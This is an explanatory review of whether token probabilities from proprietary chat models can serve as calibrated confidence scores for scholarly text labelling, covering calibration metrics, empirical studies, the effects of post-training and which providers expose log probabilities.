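# Token probabilities as a measure of confidence in proprietary language models: calibration, withheld data and human review

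## Token probabilities, confidence and calibration explained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a passage, it computes how probable each entry in its vocabulary is as the next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. These pieces, called *tokens*, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model computes these probabilities for every answer, even if the user never sees them. They could help scholars who use language models to label texts, code data or interpret documents. If a model labels a newspaper editorial as supporting a bill, for example, the probability of the word "supports" looks like a measure of the model's confidence in the label. How well it measures confidence depends on how the model produces the probability and what the user wants it to match.

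### From scores to token probabilities

The last layer of the model produces one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real number, negative ones included. A function called the *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is a setting called the *temperature*; $T = 1$ leaves the logits as they are. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. Suppose only two tokens are at all likely, "supports" with a logit of 2.2 and "opposes" with a logit of 0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are about 9.03 and 1, so "supports" has a probability of 9.03/10.03, or 0.90.

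Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that figure to 0.75, and lowering it to 0.5 raises it to 0.99. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the options approach equal probability at very high temperatures, while the leading option's probability approaches 1 at very low ones. The order of the options never changes. Most users adjust the temperature to make a model's writing more or less varied, but statisticians also use it to correct a classifier whose probabilities are too high. This correction doesn't require the logits, since Mattei and Loureiro show that rescaling the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same result. It can therefore be used when a provider returns probabilities but withholds the logits, as Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) found with OpenAI's service in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*.

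Such services return the natural logarithm of the probability, called the *log probability* or "logprob". It is 0 for a probability of 1 and negative for anything less. The exponential function undoes the logarithm, so a logprob of -0.105 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.105}$, about 0.90. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a worked guide for programmers, gives an example close to a scholar's task. A model classified headlines as technology, politics, sports or art, and one headline was about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. For that headline, "Art" had a logprob of -0.028 (a probability of 0.97) and "Sports" had a logprob of -4.278 (0.014).

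### Base, chat and reasoning models

The meaning of a token probability depends on which stages of training the model has completed. A *base model* has completed only the first stage, pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. Its probabilities estimate how often a given token follows a given passage in that kind of text.

Very few scholars work with base models. The products in common use are *chat models*, which developers make by training base models further, a stage called *post-training*. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper on what these probabilities mean, describes the usual steps. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with helpful responses. They then use reinforcement learning to make responses that earn a high reward, such as those people prefer, more probable. Each response receives its own reward,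 so the average reward is highest when the model gives all the probability to the best response. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which limits this concentration of probability but does not remove it. A *reasoning model* has had further training of this sort and writes out its reasoning before its answer, so the probabilities of its answer tokens depend on that reasoning as well as on the question. Providers of proprietary systems usually hide the reasoning from the user.

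A second distinction is between open-weight and proprietary models. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and read every logit. The developer of a *proprietary* model keeps the weights private, and users see only what the company's service returns. Many services return no probabilities, and others return them for only a short list of tokens. OpenAI and DeepSeek supplied the 20 most probable tokens at each position when Toney-Wails and Wails ran their tests for *Certain but not Probable?* (2025).

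### Calibration and discrimination

A *confidence score* is any number between 0 and 1 used to estimate the chance that a particular answer is right. A token probability is one possible score. Two qualities make a score useful, and a score can have either without the other.

The first is *calibration*, agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers with a score of 0.8, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level:

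$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, stress that calibration is defined relative to a set of questions. A model may be well calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on nineteenth-century editorials, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it names the material. A more accurate model is also not necessarily better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that in an earlier generation of image and text classifiers, miscalibration got worse even as the error rate fell.

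*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. To show how this differs from calibration, Plaut and colleagues describe a hypothetical model whose score is 0.9 for every right answer and 0.8 for every wrong one. The ranking is perfect, so a user who knew the pattern could pick out every error. Yet the model is badly miscalibrated, because the answers with a score of 0.8 are never right.

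Three measures recur in the literature. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into $B$ groups by score and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If 60 answers have an average score of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and another 40 have an average score and an accuracy of 0.6, the expected calibration error (ECE) is (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.06.

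The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong answer with the same score adds 0.81, so a lower sum is better and confident errors raise it the most.

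Discrimination has its own measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Despite the name it has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.85 means that when a right answer is paired at random with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher score in about 85 of 100 pairs, ignoring ties. At 0.5, the score ranks answers no better than chance.

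The table applies all three to invented models that each get 70 of 100 answers right.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every right answer, 0.8 for every wrong one | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for 50 answers (45 right), 0.5 for the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help anyone find the errors. The first is more useful despite its higher ECE, because checking a few answers by hand would show what its scores mean. Their Brier scores are almost the same even though their faults are opposite, which is a reason to report more than one measure. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If all 100 of the first model's answers are put into one group, its ECE drops from 0.31 to 0.17, because overconfidence on wrong answers partly cancels underconfidence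 on right ones. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, it also does not show whether a model is overconfident, as chat models usually are, or underconfident.

### Three readings of a token probability

Suppose the model assigns the token "supports" a probability of 0.90 when it labels the editorial. This is the chance the model computes that "supports" comes next. The model does not compute the chance that the label is right or the share of people who would label the editorial the same way, though a scholar might read the 0.90 as either.

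For a base model, "next" means next in text like its training data. For a chat model, it means next in the model's own reply. If the user asked the same question many times at a temperature of 1, about nine in ten replies would begin with "supports". Toney-Wails and Wails show that these probabilities can be very different from those of real events. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and DeepSeek-Chat five times to flip a coin and five times to flip a fair coin. Both models answered "heads" every time, with an average probability of at least 0.998. That figure accurately predicted what the models would write, but not how a fair coin would land. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 always answered 4, with a probability above 0.9, whereas the probability with a fair die is one in six.

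Wagner and Abend argue that the probability that a model writes a label can differ from the probability that the label is right, and they illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone has to call each toss. Calling heads every time gets about 60 calls in 100 right, while calling heads on a random 60% of tosses gets only about 52 right. Training that rewards correct responses therefore pushes the probability of writing "heads" towards 1, while the probability that "heads" is right stays at 0.6. Wagner and Abend conclude that much of what researchers report as overconfidence is a "category error", because the two probabilities were never meant to match. They propose that models write out their probabilities instead, though they acknowledge that these are often poorly calibrated too.

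Their argument shows that the two quantities need not match, but it leaves open whether the token probability still carries information about correctness. A model might assign a probability of 0.99 to its answers on easy editorials and 0.85 to those on hard ones. Both figures could be too high, yet the answers on easy editorials could still be more likely to be correct. Only a comparison with hand-checked answers can show whether they are, and a high probability alone is weak evidence. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model had to judge whether a short article on Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer certain questions in full. The guide lists two of the questions as "only partially covered". The model answered "false" for one with a probability of 0.991, and "true" for the other with 0.996. By the guide's own classification, the second answer is wrong.

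Token probabilities are harder to interpret when answers are longer than one word, because each probability belongs to a particular wording and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues use the example of the capital of France, for which a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The probability is divided among these versions although the answer is the same. Using one-word labels from a fixed list avoids most of this difficulty.

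The last way to read token probabilities, as the share of people who would agree with an answer, is common in survey research. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes it as standard practice to treat the probabilities of the answer options as a distribution of opinion, but notes that they are usually much more concentrated than real opinion. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured the difference on questions from the World Values Survey, using three open-weight chat models. They compared entropy, which is low when a distribution is concentrated on one option and high when it is spread out. Entropy averaged 0.766 for human answers and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the models' token probabilities. When the same models wrote out a percentage for each option, entropy rose to between 0.83 and 0.87, slightly above the human average. When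 the models answered on behalf of a particular country, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability on 37% of the questions, so the written percentages evidently don't just reproduce the token probabilities.

Token probabilities could match public opinion perfectly and still not show what is true. Wagner and Abend cite a survey of American adults in which roughly 10% held that the Earth is flat; a model with matching token probabilities would assert a flat Earth in about one conversation in ten. A similar but less obvious problem arises in text labelling. If seven of ten trained coders read an editorial as supporting the bill, and the project adopts the majority view as its *gold label*, the label against which it checks the model, then "supports" counts as right even though the share of coders who agree is only 0.7. A scholar who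 wants to measure disagreement among readers therefore needs a different target from one who wants to find the model's mistakes.

### Epistemic risk

Newton (2022), in *Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk*, defines epistemic risk as "the risk of believing in error". For research, the definition should also cover unsupported beliefs that happen to be true, so *epistemic risk* here means the risk of forming a false or unsupported belief. On the standard philosophical account that Newton reviews, the size of a risk is the probability of the bad outcome given a body of evidence, and a confidence score is part of that evidence. If a scholar knows only that a model gets 90% of its labels right, each label carries the same 10% risk of error. With a calibrated score that also separates likely errors from likely correct labels, the scholar might find that some labels carry a 1% risk and others 45%,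 and can decide which ones to reread.

Without a score, a doubtful label looks the same as a safe one, and the model's wording is a poor substitute for the score. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models tend not to express certainty or doubt, and that when they do, they lean too far towards certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reported large gaps between a model's internal confidence and how assertive its prose is. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe a further risk, specific to classification. When a model forces a borderline text into a definite category, researchers lose sight of the ambiguous cases that might have led them to revise their categories.

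## How well calibrated the token probabilities of chat models are

Researchers test token probabilities as a measure of confidence by asking a model questions with known answers and checking how often the answers at each level of probability are right. Most use multiple-choice questions, because the model can reply with a single letter, which has a single token probability. Labelling texts from a fixed list also means choosing among set options, so these tests are relevant to scholars who use models for that task. The tests show that chat models' probabilities are usually too high, although in the more accurate models right answers still tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

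### Base models and early comparisons

Later work starts from a result on base models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (weights). They used multiple-choice questions with lettered options in the prompt, and compared the probability of each letter with how often it was correct. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of question sets, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size, and also when the prompt included a few worked examples.

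Calibration depended a good deal on the question format. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell markedly. They also expected poor calibration when a model answers without seeing the options, because the probability is then split among paraphrases of the same answer. A scholar who lists the permitted labels in the prompt is therefore using the format that gave better calibration. Adding a residual label such as "neither" may lower accuracy and calibration somewhat, so its effect is worth checking separately.

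Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These models' probabilities seemed miscalibrated at first, but adjusting a single number, the temperature, made them fairly well calibrated on several of the tests. Post-training must therefore have exaggerated the differences between the probabilities more than it changed their order.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the calibration of a proprietary model before and after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues have since cited it as evidence that base models are calibrated token by token, and Plaut and colleagues have cited it as part of the evidence that chat models are overconfident. A company can make this comparison because it has both versions of its model, but its customers usually see only the chat version.

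*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the calibration of two models on official practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with only 55% for the older GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. Users therefore can't assume without checking that a probability of 0.96 means the same thing in one model as in another. The paper suggested that calibration may improve as models get larger, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

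### Fifteen chat models on five question sets

The 2025 version of the study by Plaut and colleagues covers 15 chat models, of which 13 are open-weight and two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are from OpenAI. The questions came from five public sets, which cover school science, likely continuations of a passage, academic and professional subjects, common misconceptions, and sentences where the reader must work out which person is meant. Each model received 21,407 questions in two phrasings, for a total of 642,210 prompts across all models. The prompts asked for a letter with no explanation. The researchers always took the model's most probable token and recorded the probability of the answer letter.

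They then sorted each model's answers into ten equally large groups by probability and compared the average probability in each group with the share of right answers. Most models were clearly overconfident, with probabilities above 0.95 on answers that were right only about 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was -0.07, which indicates almost no linear relation. A model's version could matter more than its accuracy. Meta's Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration error than its Llama 3.0 models, though the two generations were about equally accurate. An update can evidently change what a probability means without changing how accurate the answers are.

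Discrimination followed a different pattern. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its AUROC was 0.81, so the models that got more questions right also tended to have probabilities that separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Five of the 15 show the range:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.525 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.756 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.602 |
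| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 |

The probabilities of Falcon 7B, a weak early model, are almost useless for finding errors. Accuracy alone does not guarantee a useful score, since Mixtral 8x7B is slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but its probabilities are far worse at ranking answers. The study also tested the largest raw logit as a score for the 13 open-weight models. The probability did better for 10 of them, including Llama 3.1 70B (0.833 against 0.674), so users of OpenAI's service, which does not return logits, may be missing little.

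The 2024 version of the study by Plaut and colleagues tested 14 models, with GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o. Its correlations were -0.21 for calibration error and 0.83 for AUROC, and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest AUROC, 0.855. The agreement between the two versions shows that the pattern holds when some of the models change, but it is not an independent replication because the versions share most of their models.

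The earlier version also breaks the results down by question set, and these are less encouraging for interpretive work. Average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.72 on four of the sets but only 0.58 on WinoGrande, the set about which person a sentence refers to. The models answered WinoGrande questions about as accurately as the others, but their errors were harder to detect. In one question, Neil tells Craig that "he" must look after a child that day because one of the two men did so last time, and the model has to say which man that was. The researchers note that even some people would hesitate over whether Neil is taking on the responsibility or assigning it. Of the five sets, WinoGrande is perhaps the closest to reading an ambiguous editorial. GPT-4 Turbo still had an AUROC of 0.777 on it, which suggests that AUROC falls less for stronger models on such material.

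### Medical questions and stated confidence

A user can also ask a model how sure it is. The score that the model writes in reply, in words or figures, is its *stated confidence*. In 2025, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave 2,522 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination to nine models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and six open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Google. One prompt asked for both a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, so the stated confidence and the token probability concern the same answer.

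Stated confidence hardly varied, with typical values running from 90 for one of the Llama models to 100 for GPT-3.5, whether the answers were right or wrong. In the study's results table, the AUROC ranges from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability. (The abstract gives slightly different ranges, 0.52 to 0.68 and 0.71 to 0.87.) Token probability was the better guide for all nine models, and the advantage persisted on further examinations in English, French and Chinese. But it was little help for two of the smaller models on questions from mainland China, where their AUROCs were only 0.56 and 0.59. Bentegeac and colleagues attribute this to a probable shortage of Chinese text in the training data. Token probability may be similarly unreliable for a historian working with sources in a less common language.

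GPT-4o had the best calibration of the nine, with a calibration error below 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.09, but a constant score would have done almost as well. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so if it had given every answer a probability of 1, its calibration error would have been only 0.11. A constant score of 0.89 would have had a Brier score of 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.10. An accurate model has little room to be overconfident, so its calibration error is low almost automatically. Nakkiran and colleagues plot this limit and find little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond it. The AUROC of 0.87 is better evidence that GPT-4o's probabilities carry information, because a constant score would reach only 0.5.

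The probability cut-off that best separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones rounds to 100%. Of the answers above it, 98% were right, compared with 66% of those below it. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing which answers were correct, so the gap would probably be somewhat smaller on new material. Even so, the useful differences were among probabilities such as 0.990 and 0.9999, and a scholar who stores them to two decimal places loses much of the information.

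### Why post-training changes calibration

In pretraining, the model's loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain kind of passage, "supports" follows in 70% of cases and "opposes" in 30%. If the model gives "supports" a probability of $p$, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$ and rises to 0.91 at an exaggerated $p = 0.945$. Its minimum is at 0.7, the true frequency. Statisticians call a loss *proper* if, like this one, it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

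Nakkiran and colleagues build a theory of calibration on this. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on all of them would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds such improvements when they are easy to learn, and they support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments. The argument does not require the model to be accurate, so a small model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

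Training for reward has a different optimum. The usual aim is a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With two possible answers, A and B, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(p) = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the new probability of A, $p_0$ is its probability in the starting model, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The bracket is 0 when $p$ equals $p_0$ and grows as the two diverge. Setting the derivative to zero gives

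$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward and the penalty weight $\beta$. Suppose the starting model gives "supports" a probability of 0.7 and "opposes" 0.3, the reward for "supports" is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of "supports" start at 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The factor is $e^2$, about 7.39, so the new odds are 17.24 and the new probability is 0.945. This calculation does not depend on whether the editorial supports the bill. If "supports" was right in 70% of such cases before training, it is still right in 70% of them, so the model is now overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

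The same formula explains how the ranking can survive. Suppose the starting model gives "supports" a probability of 0.9 on an easy editorial and 0.6 on a hard one. With the same reward difference for both, the probabilities rise to 0.985 and 0.917. Both are too high, but the easy editorial still ranks first. The ranking can change when the reward difference varies for reasons unrelated to the truth. If the people rating the responses especially liked decisive answers on contested topics, the difference on the hard editorial might be 2. Its probability would then rise to 0.988, above that of the easy one. Real training only approximates this optimum, and each adjustment also affects other questions, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

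Developers of reasoning models often use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward depends on the truth, but training on it still raises confidence too far. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. The average reward is then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.84, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, it raises it to 0.99. The weaker the penalty, the closer the model comes to Wagner and Abend's coin-caller, who does best by calling heads every time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the way developers train and evaluate models rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing.

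One experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues fits this account closely. They compared the base model Mistral 7B with two models derived from it. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to predict the text of good responses and so kept a proper loss. The second had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The base and supervised models were fairly well calibrated, but the preference-trained one was badly miscalibrated. In this family, at least, learning to follow instructions did little harm to calibration compared with preference training.

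Preference training may not be the only cause of poor calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that instruction tuning also damages calibration and that the chat format adds to the damage, because models are more confident in an answer they gave than in the same answer when a user supplies it. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that current post-training can also make models worse at representing a range of possible outputs. It proposes another post-training method that often widens the range again, so the narrowing comes from the methods in common use, and developers could choose others.

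### Longer answers and reasoning

Everything so far concerns one-token answers. For longer answers, Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration over meanings. They drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share as the confidence score. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, in whatever words, the score is 0.7. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems.

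Base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated in nearly every test when they gave a short answer or a single sentence. Many of the post-trained versions were not well calibrated, and these were usually overconfident. When a model chooses a label from a fixed list, the share of repeated samples that give a label is an estimate of its token probability, so this result agrees with the multiple-choice studies and extends their findings to free text.

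Reasoning disrupted calibration even in base models. When a base model worked through a mathematical problem before answering, it became underconfident. On school-level problems, its most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on the school-level problems and overconfident on the harder, competition-level ones. According to the theory, pretraining calibrates a model's answers only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how those answers will be distributed. It can do this for "What is the capital of France?" but generally not for a long calculation, because the final answer depends on steps it has not yet taken. To check this, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution directly from the question. Where the add-on's predictions were close,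 the underlying model tended to be well calibrated.

For a scholar who reads the probability of a single answer token, reasoning creates a further difficulty. The chance that a reasoning model gives a certain answer is an average over all the lines of reasoning $r$ it might have written:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}) = \sum_{r} P(r\mid\text{question})\,P(\text{answer}\mid r,\,\text{question})$$

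When a model reasons before it answers, a single run gives only the probability of the label given the reasoning in that run. Suppose the model concludes in seven of ten runs that an editorial supports a bill, and in the other three that it opposes the bill. Once the model has written its conclusion, it gives the matching label a probability of perhaps 0.99. The scholar therefore sees 0.99 on every run, whichever label comes out, although the overall probability of "supports" is only about 0.70.

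*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that individual token probabilities in mathematical reasoning could be poorly calibrated and "highly saturated", meaning bunched up near 1. Patterns in the probabilities across the whole reasoning process gave a more reliable signal. This finding is much more useful for open-weight models, where the person running the model can read every token, than for proprietary systems that hide their reasoning.

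### Whether the probabilities are usable

Token probabilities have consistently been useful for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. They outperformed stated confidence for all nine models in the medical study. For the strongest models that Plaut and colleagues tested, they distinguished right from wrong answers well, and 20 questions with known answers were enough to set a workable rule for withholding doubtful answers. The distortion also appears correctable. Kadavath and colleagues largely removed it with a temperature adjustment, and *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* likewise recovered useful signals from poorly calibrated scores by correcting them afterwards. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to calibrate the chat model made from it, with pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.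 This approach requires access to both models, but it reflects a widely shared view that post-training obscures the information without destroying it.

These results may not carry over to scholarship. Examination questions have one undisputed answer, and a model often gets them wrong because it lacks a fact. Bentegeac and colleagues observed that the probability then tends to spread over several options, so the error can be detected from its low score. But a model that regularly takes irony at face value could label every ironic editorial "supports" with a probability of 0.999, and no cut-off would find those errors. Even on medical questions, 13% of the wrong answers from GPT-4o lay above the best cut-off, as did 37% of those from GPT-3.5. The poor results on WinoGrande suggest that ambiguous language makes errors harder to spot, and Plaut and colleagues warn against assuming that their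 method will work equally well outside multiple-choice tests.

The sceptic's argument is a strong reason not to trust a probability on unfamiliar material, but a weaker reason not to use probabilities to rank cases. On the present evidence, a scholar cannot assume that a label at 0.95 has a 5% risk of error, but has fairly good reason to expect labels at 0.95 to be wrong more often than labels at 0.999, provided that the model is accurate on the task and answers without reasoning first. To find out how much more often, the scholar has to check cases of the same kind by hand. These checks also show whether confident errors cluster in one type of text, which an overall AUROC would hide.

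Another limitation is that the proprietary models in the multiple-choice studies (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) are all several generations old. Calibration changed from one version to another within the Llama family, so these results cannot replace tests of GPT-5.1 or any later model, even with reasoning switched off. Plaut and colleagues expect discrimination to keep improving as models become more capable, but they limit that forecast to "the current fine-tuning paradigm", and reasoning models have since had a good deal of other training. The studies also exclude models because their log probabilities were unavailable at the time. For this reason, Bentegeac and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and Plaut and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini.

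## Which providers return token probabilities, and why others withhold them

Access to token probabilities depends on the provider, the model and sometimes one setting in the request. As of late 2026, OpenAI allows requests for them on some models, but only when the model does not reason before it answers. It refuses them on others, including GPT-6 Astra. The rules have changed several times since 2023, so any statement about access needs a date.

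### OpenAI's rule for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI lets programmers set a model's *reasoning effort*, which controls how much reasoning it writes before answering. The lowest setting is "none". As of 22 October 2026, OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the temperature setting and any request for log probabilities unless the effort is "none".

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have a "none" setting, so researchers can request log probabilities from them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, so under the rule neither provides log probabilities. OpenAI also says that Astra doesn't provide them in the 3 September 2026 entry of its *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to the service.

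Researchers can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it returns token probabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol, and a project that switched from the older model to the newer one would have lost access to them. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two more models in November. All three are newer than the October version of the guide, so researchers should test them before assuming that the guide's rule applies.

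Reasoning effort defaults to "none" in GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, but to "medium" in GPT-5.6. A program that requests token probabilities without setting the reasoning effort could therefore work with GPT-5.2 and fail with GPT-5.6, so setting it to "none" explicitly is safer. The resulting probability describes the answer the model gives without reasoning. If a labelling task needs reasoning to reach acceptable accuracy, the researcher has to choose between better labels and token probabilities.

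### Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others

For Google and Anthropic, the evidence is older. Bentegeac and colleagues left Gemini and Claude out of their medical study, published in 2025, because the log probabilities were unavailable. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* (Podivin), a thread on Google's developer forum, a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash for log probabilities produced an error, and a reply confirmed that Gemini did not yet support them "under OpenAI compatibility". That reply covers only the interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's service, and Google's own interface may follow different rules. Users have reported that access for Gemini 2.5 models stopped in October 2025. These reports do not establish Google's current policy, but they are a good reason to test Gemini before designing a project around it.

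DeepSeek returned the 20 most probable tokens at each position when Toney-Wails and Wails tested DeepSeek-Chat in 2025. This may not hold for DeepSeek's later models or for models that reason before answering.

| Provider and model | Token probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Requests permitted at reasoning effort "none" only | OpenAI, 22 October 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Sol | Excluded, because the model has no "none" setting | OpenAI, 22 October 2026 |
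| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Not supported | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 |
| Google: Gemini | Unavailable to one research team | Bentegeac and colleagues, 2025 |
| Anthropic: Claude | Unavailable to one research team | Bentegeac and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek: DeepSeek-Chat | 20 most probable tokens returned | Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025 |

The dependable way to check whether a model from xAI, Mistral or any other provider returns token probabilities is to read the current reference page for that exact model and then send a trial request. Some providers also publish the weights of certain models, as Mistral did with Mixtral 8x7B. Researchers who run these models themselves can get token probabilities even if the provider's service withholds them.

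### How access at OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's chat models did not supply log probabilities at first. In *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, a 2023 thread on the company's forum, a customer said their product relied on log probabilities from an older service, and a reply quoted a statement that the company was working to add them to the chat service. OpenAI added them to its TypeScript library on 17 December 2023, according to the library's *Changelog* (2023). Three days later it published its guide to using them, which then described a limit of five alternatives per position.

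OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, interrupted this access when they were released on 12 September 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*). A copy of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* lists log probabilities among the features that these models did not support during their test phase, and gives the temperature as fixed at 1.

OpenAI extended the restriction to its main line of models with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI, requesting log probabilities from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano returns an error. One customer in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had been using them to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents. After switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, the customer had to stop requesting them and asked other users for another way to score confidence.

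OpenAI then restored some access to token probabilities. GPT-5.1, whose first version dates from November 2025, and GPT-5.2 accept requests for them when reasoning effort is set to "none". The same rule currently applies to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Requests for token probabilities can fail even when the documentation permits them. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users compared requests to several models at effort "none". One reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives, whereas GPT-5.1 returned up to five. Another user later received 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These tests were informal, and OpenAI can change the service at any time, so the faults may no longer exist.

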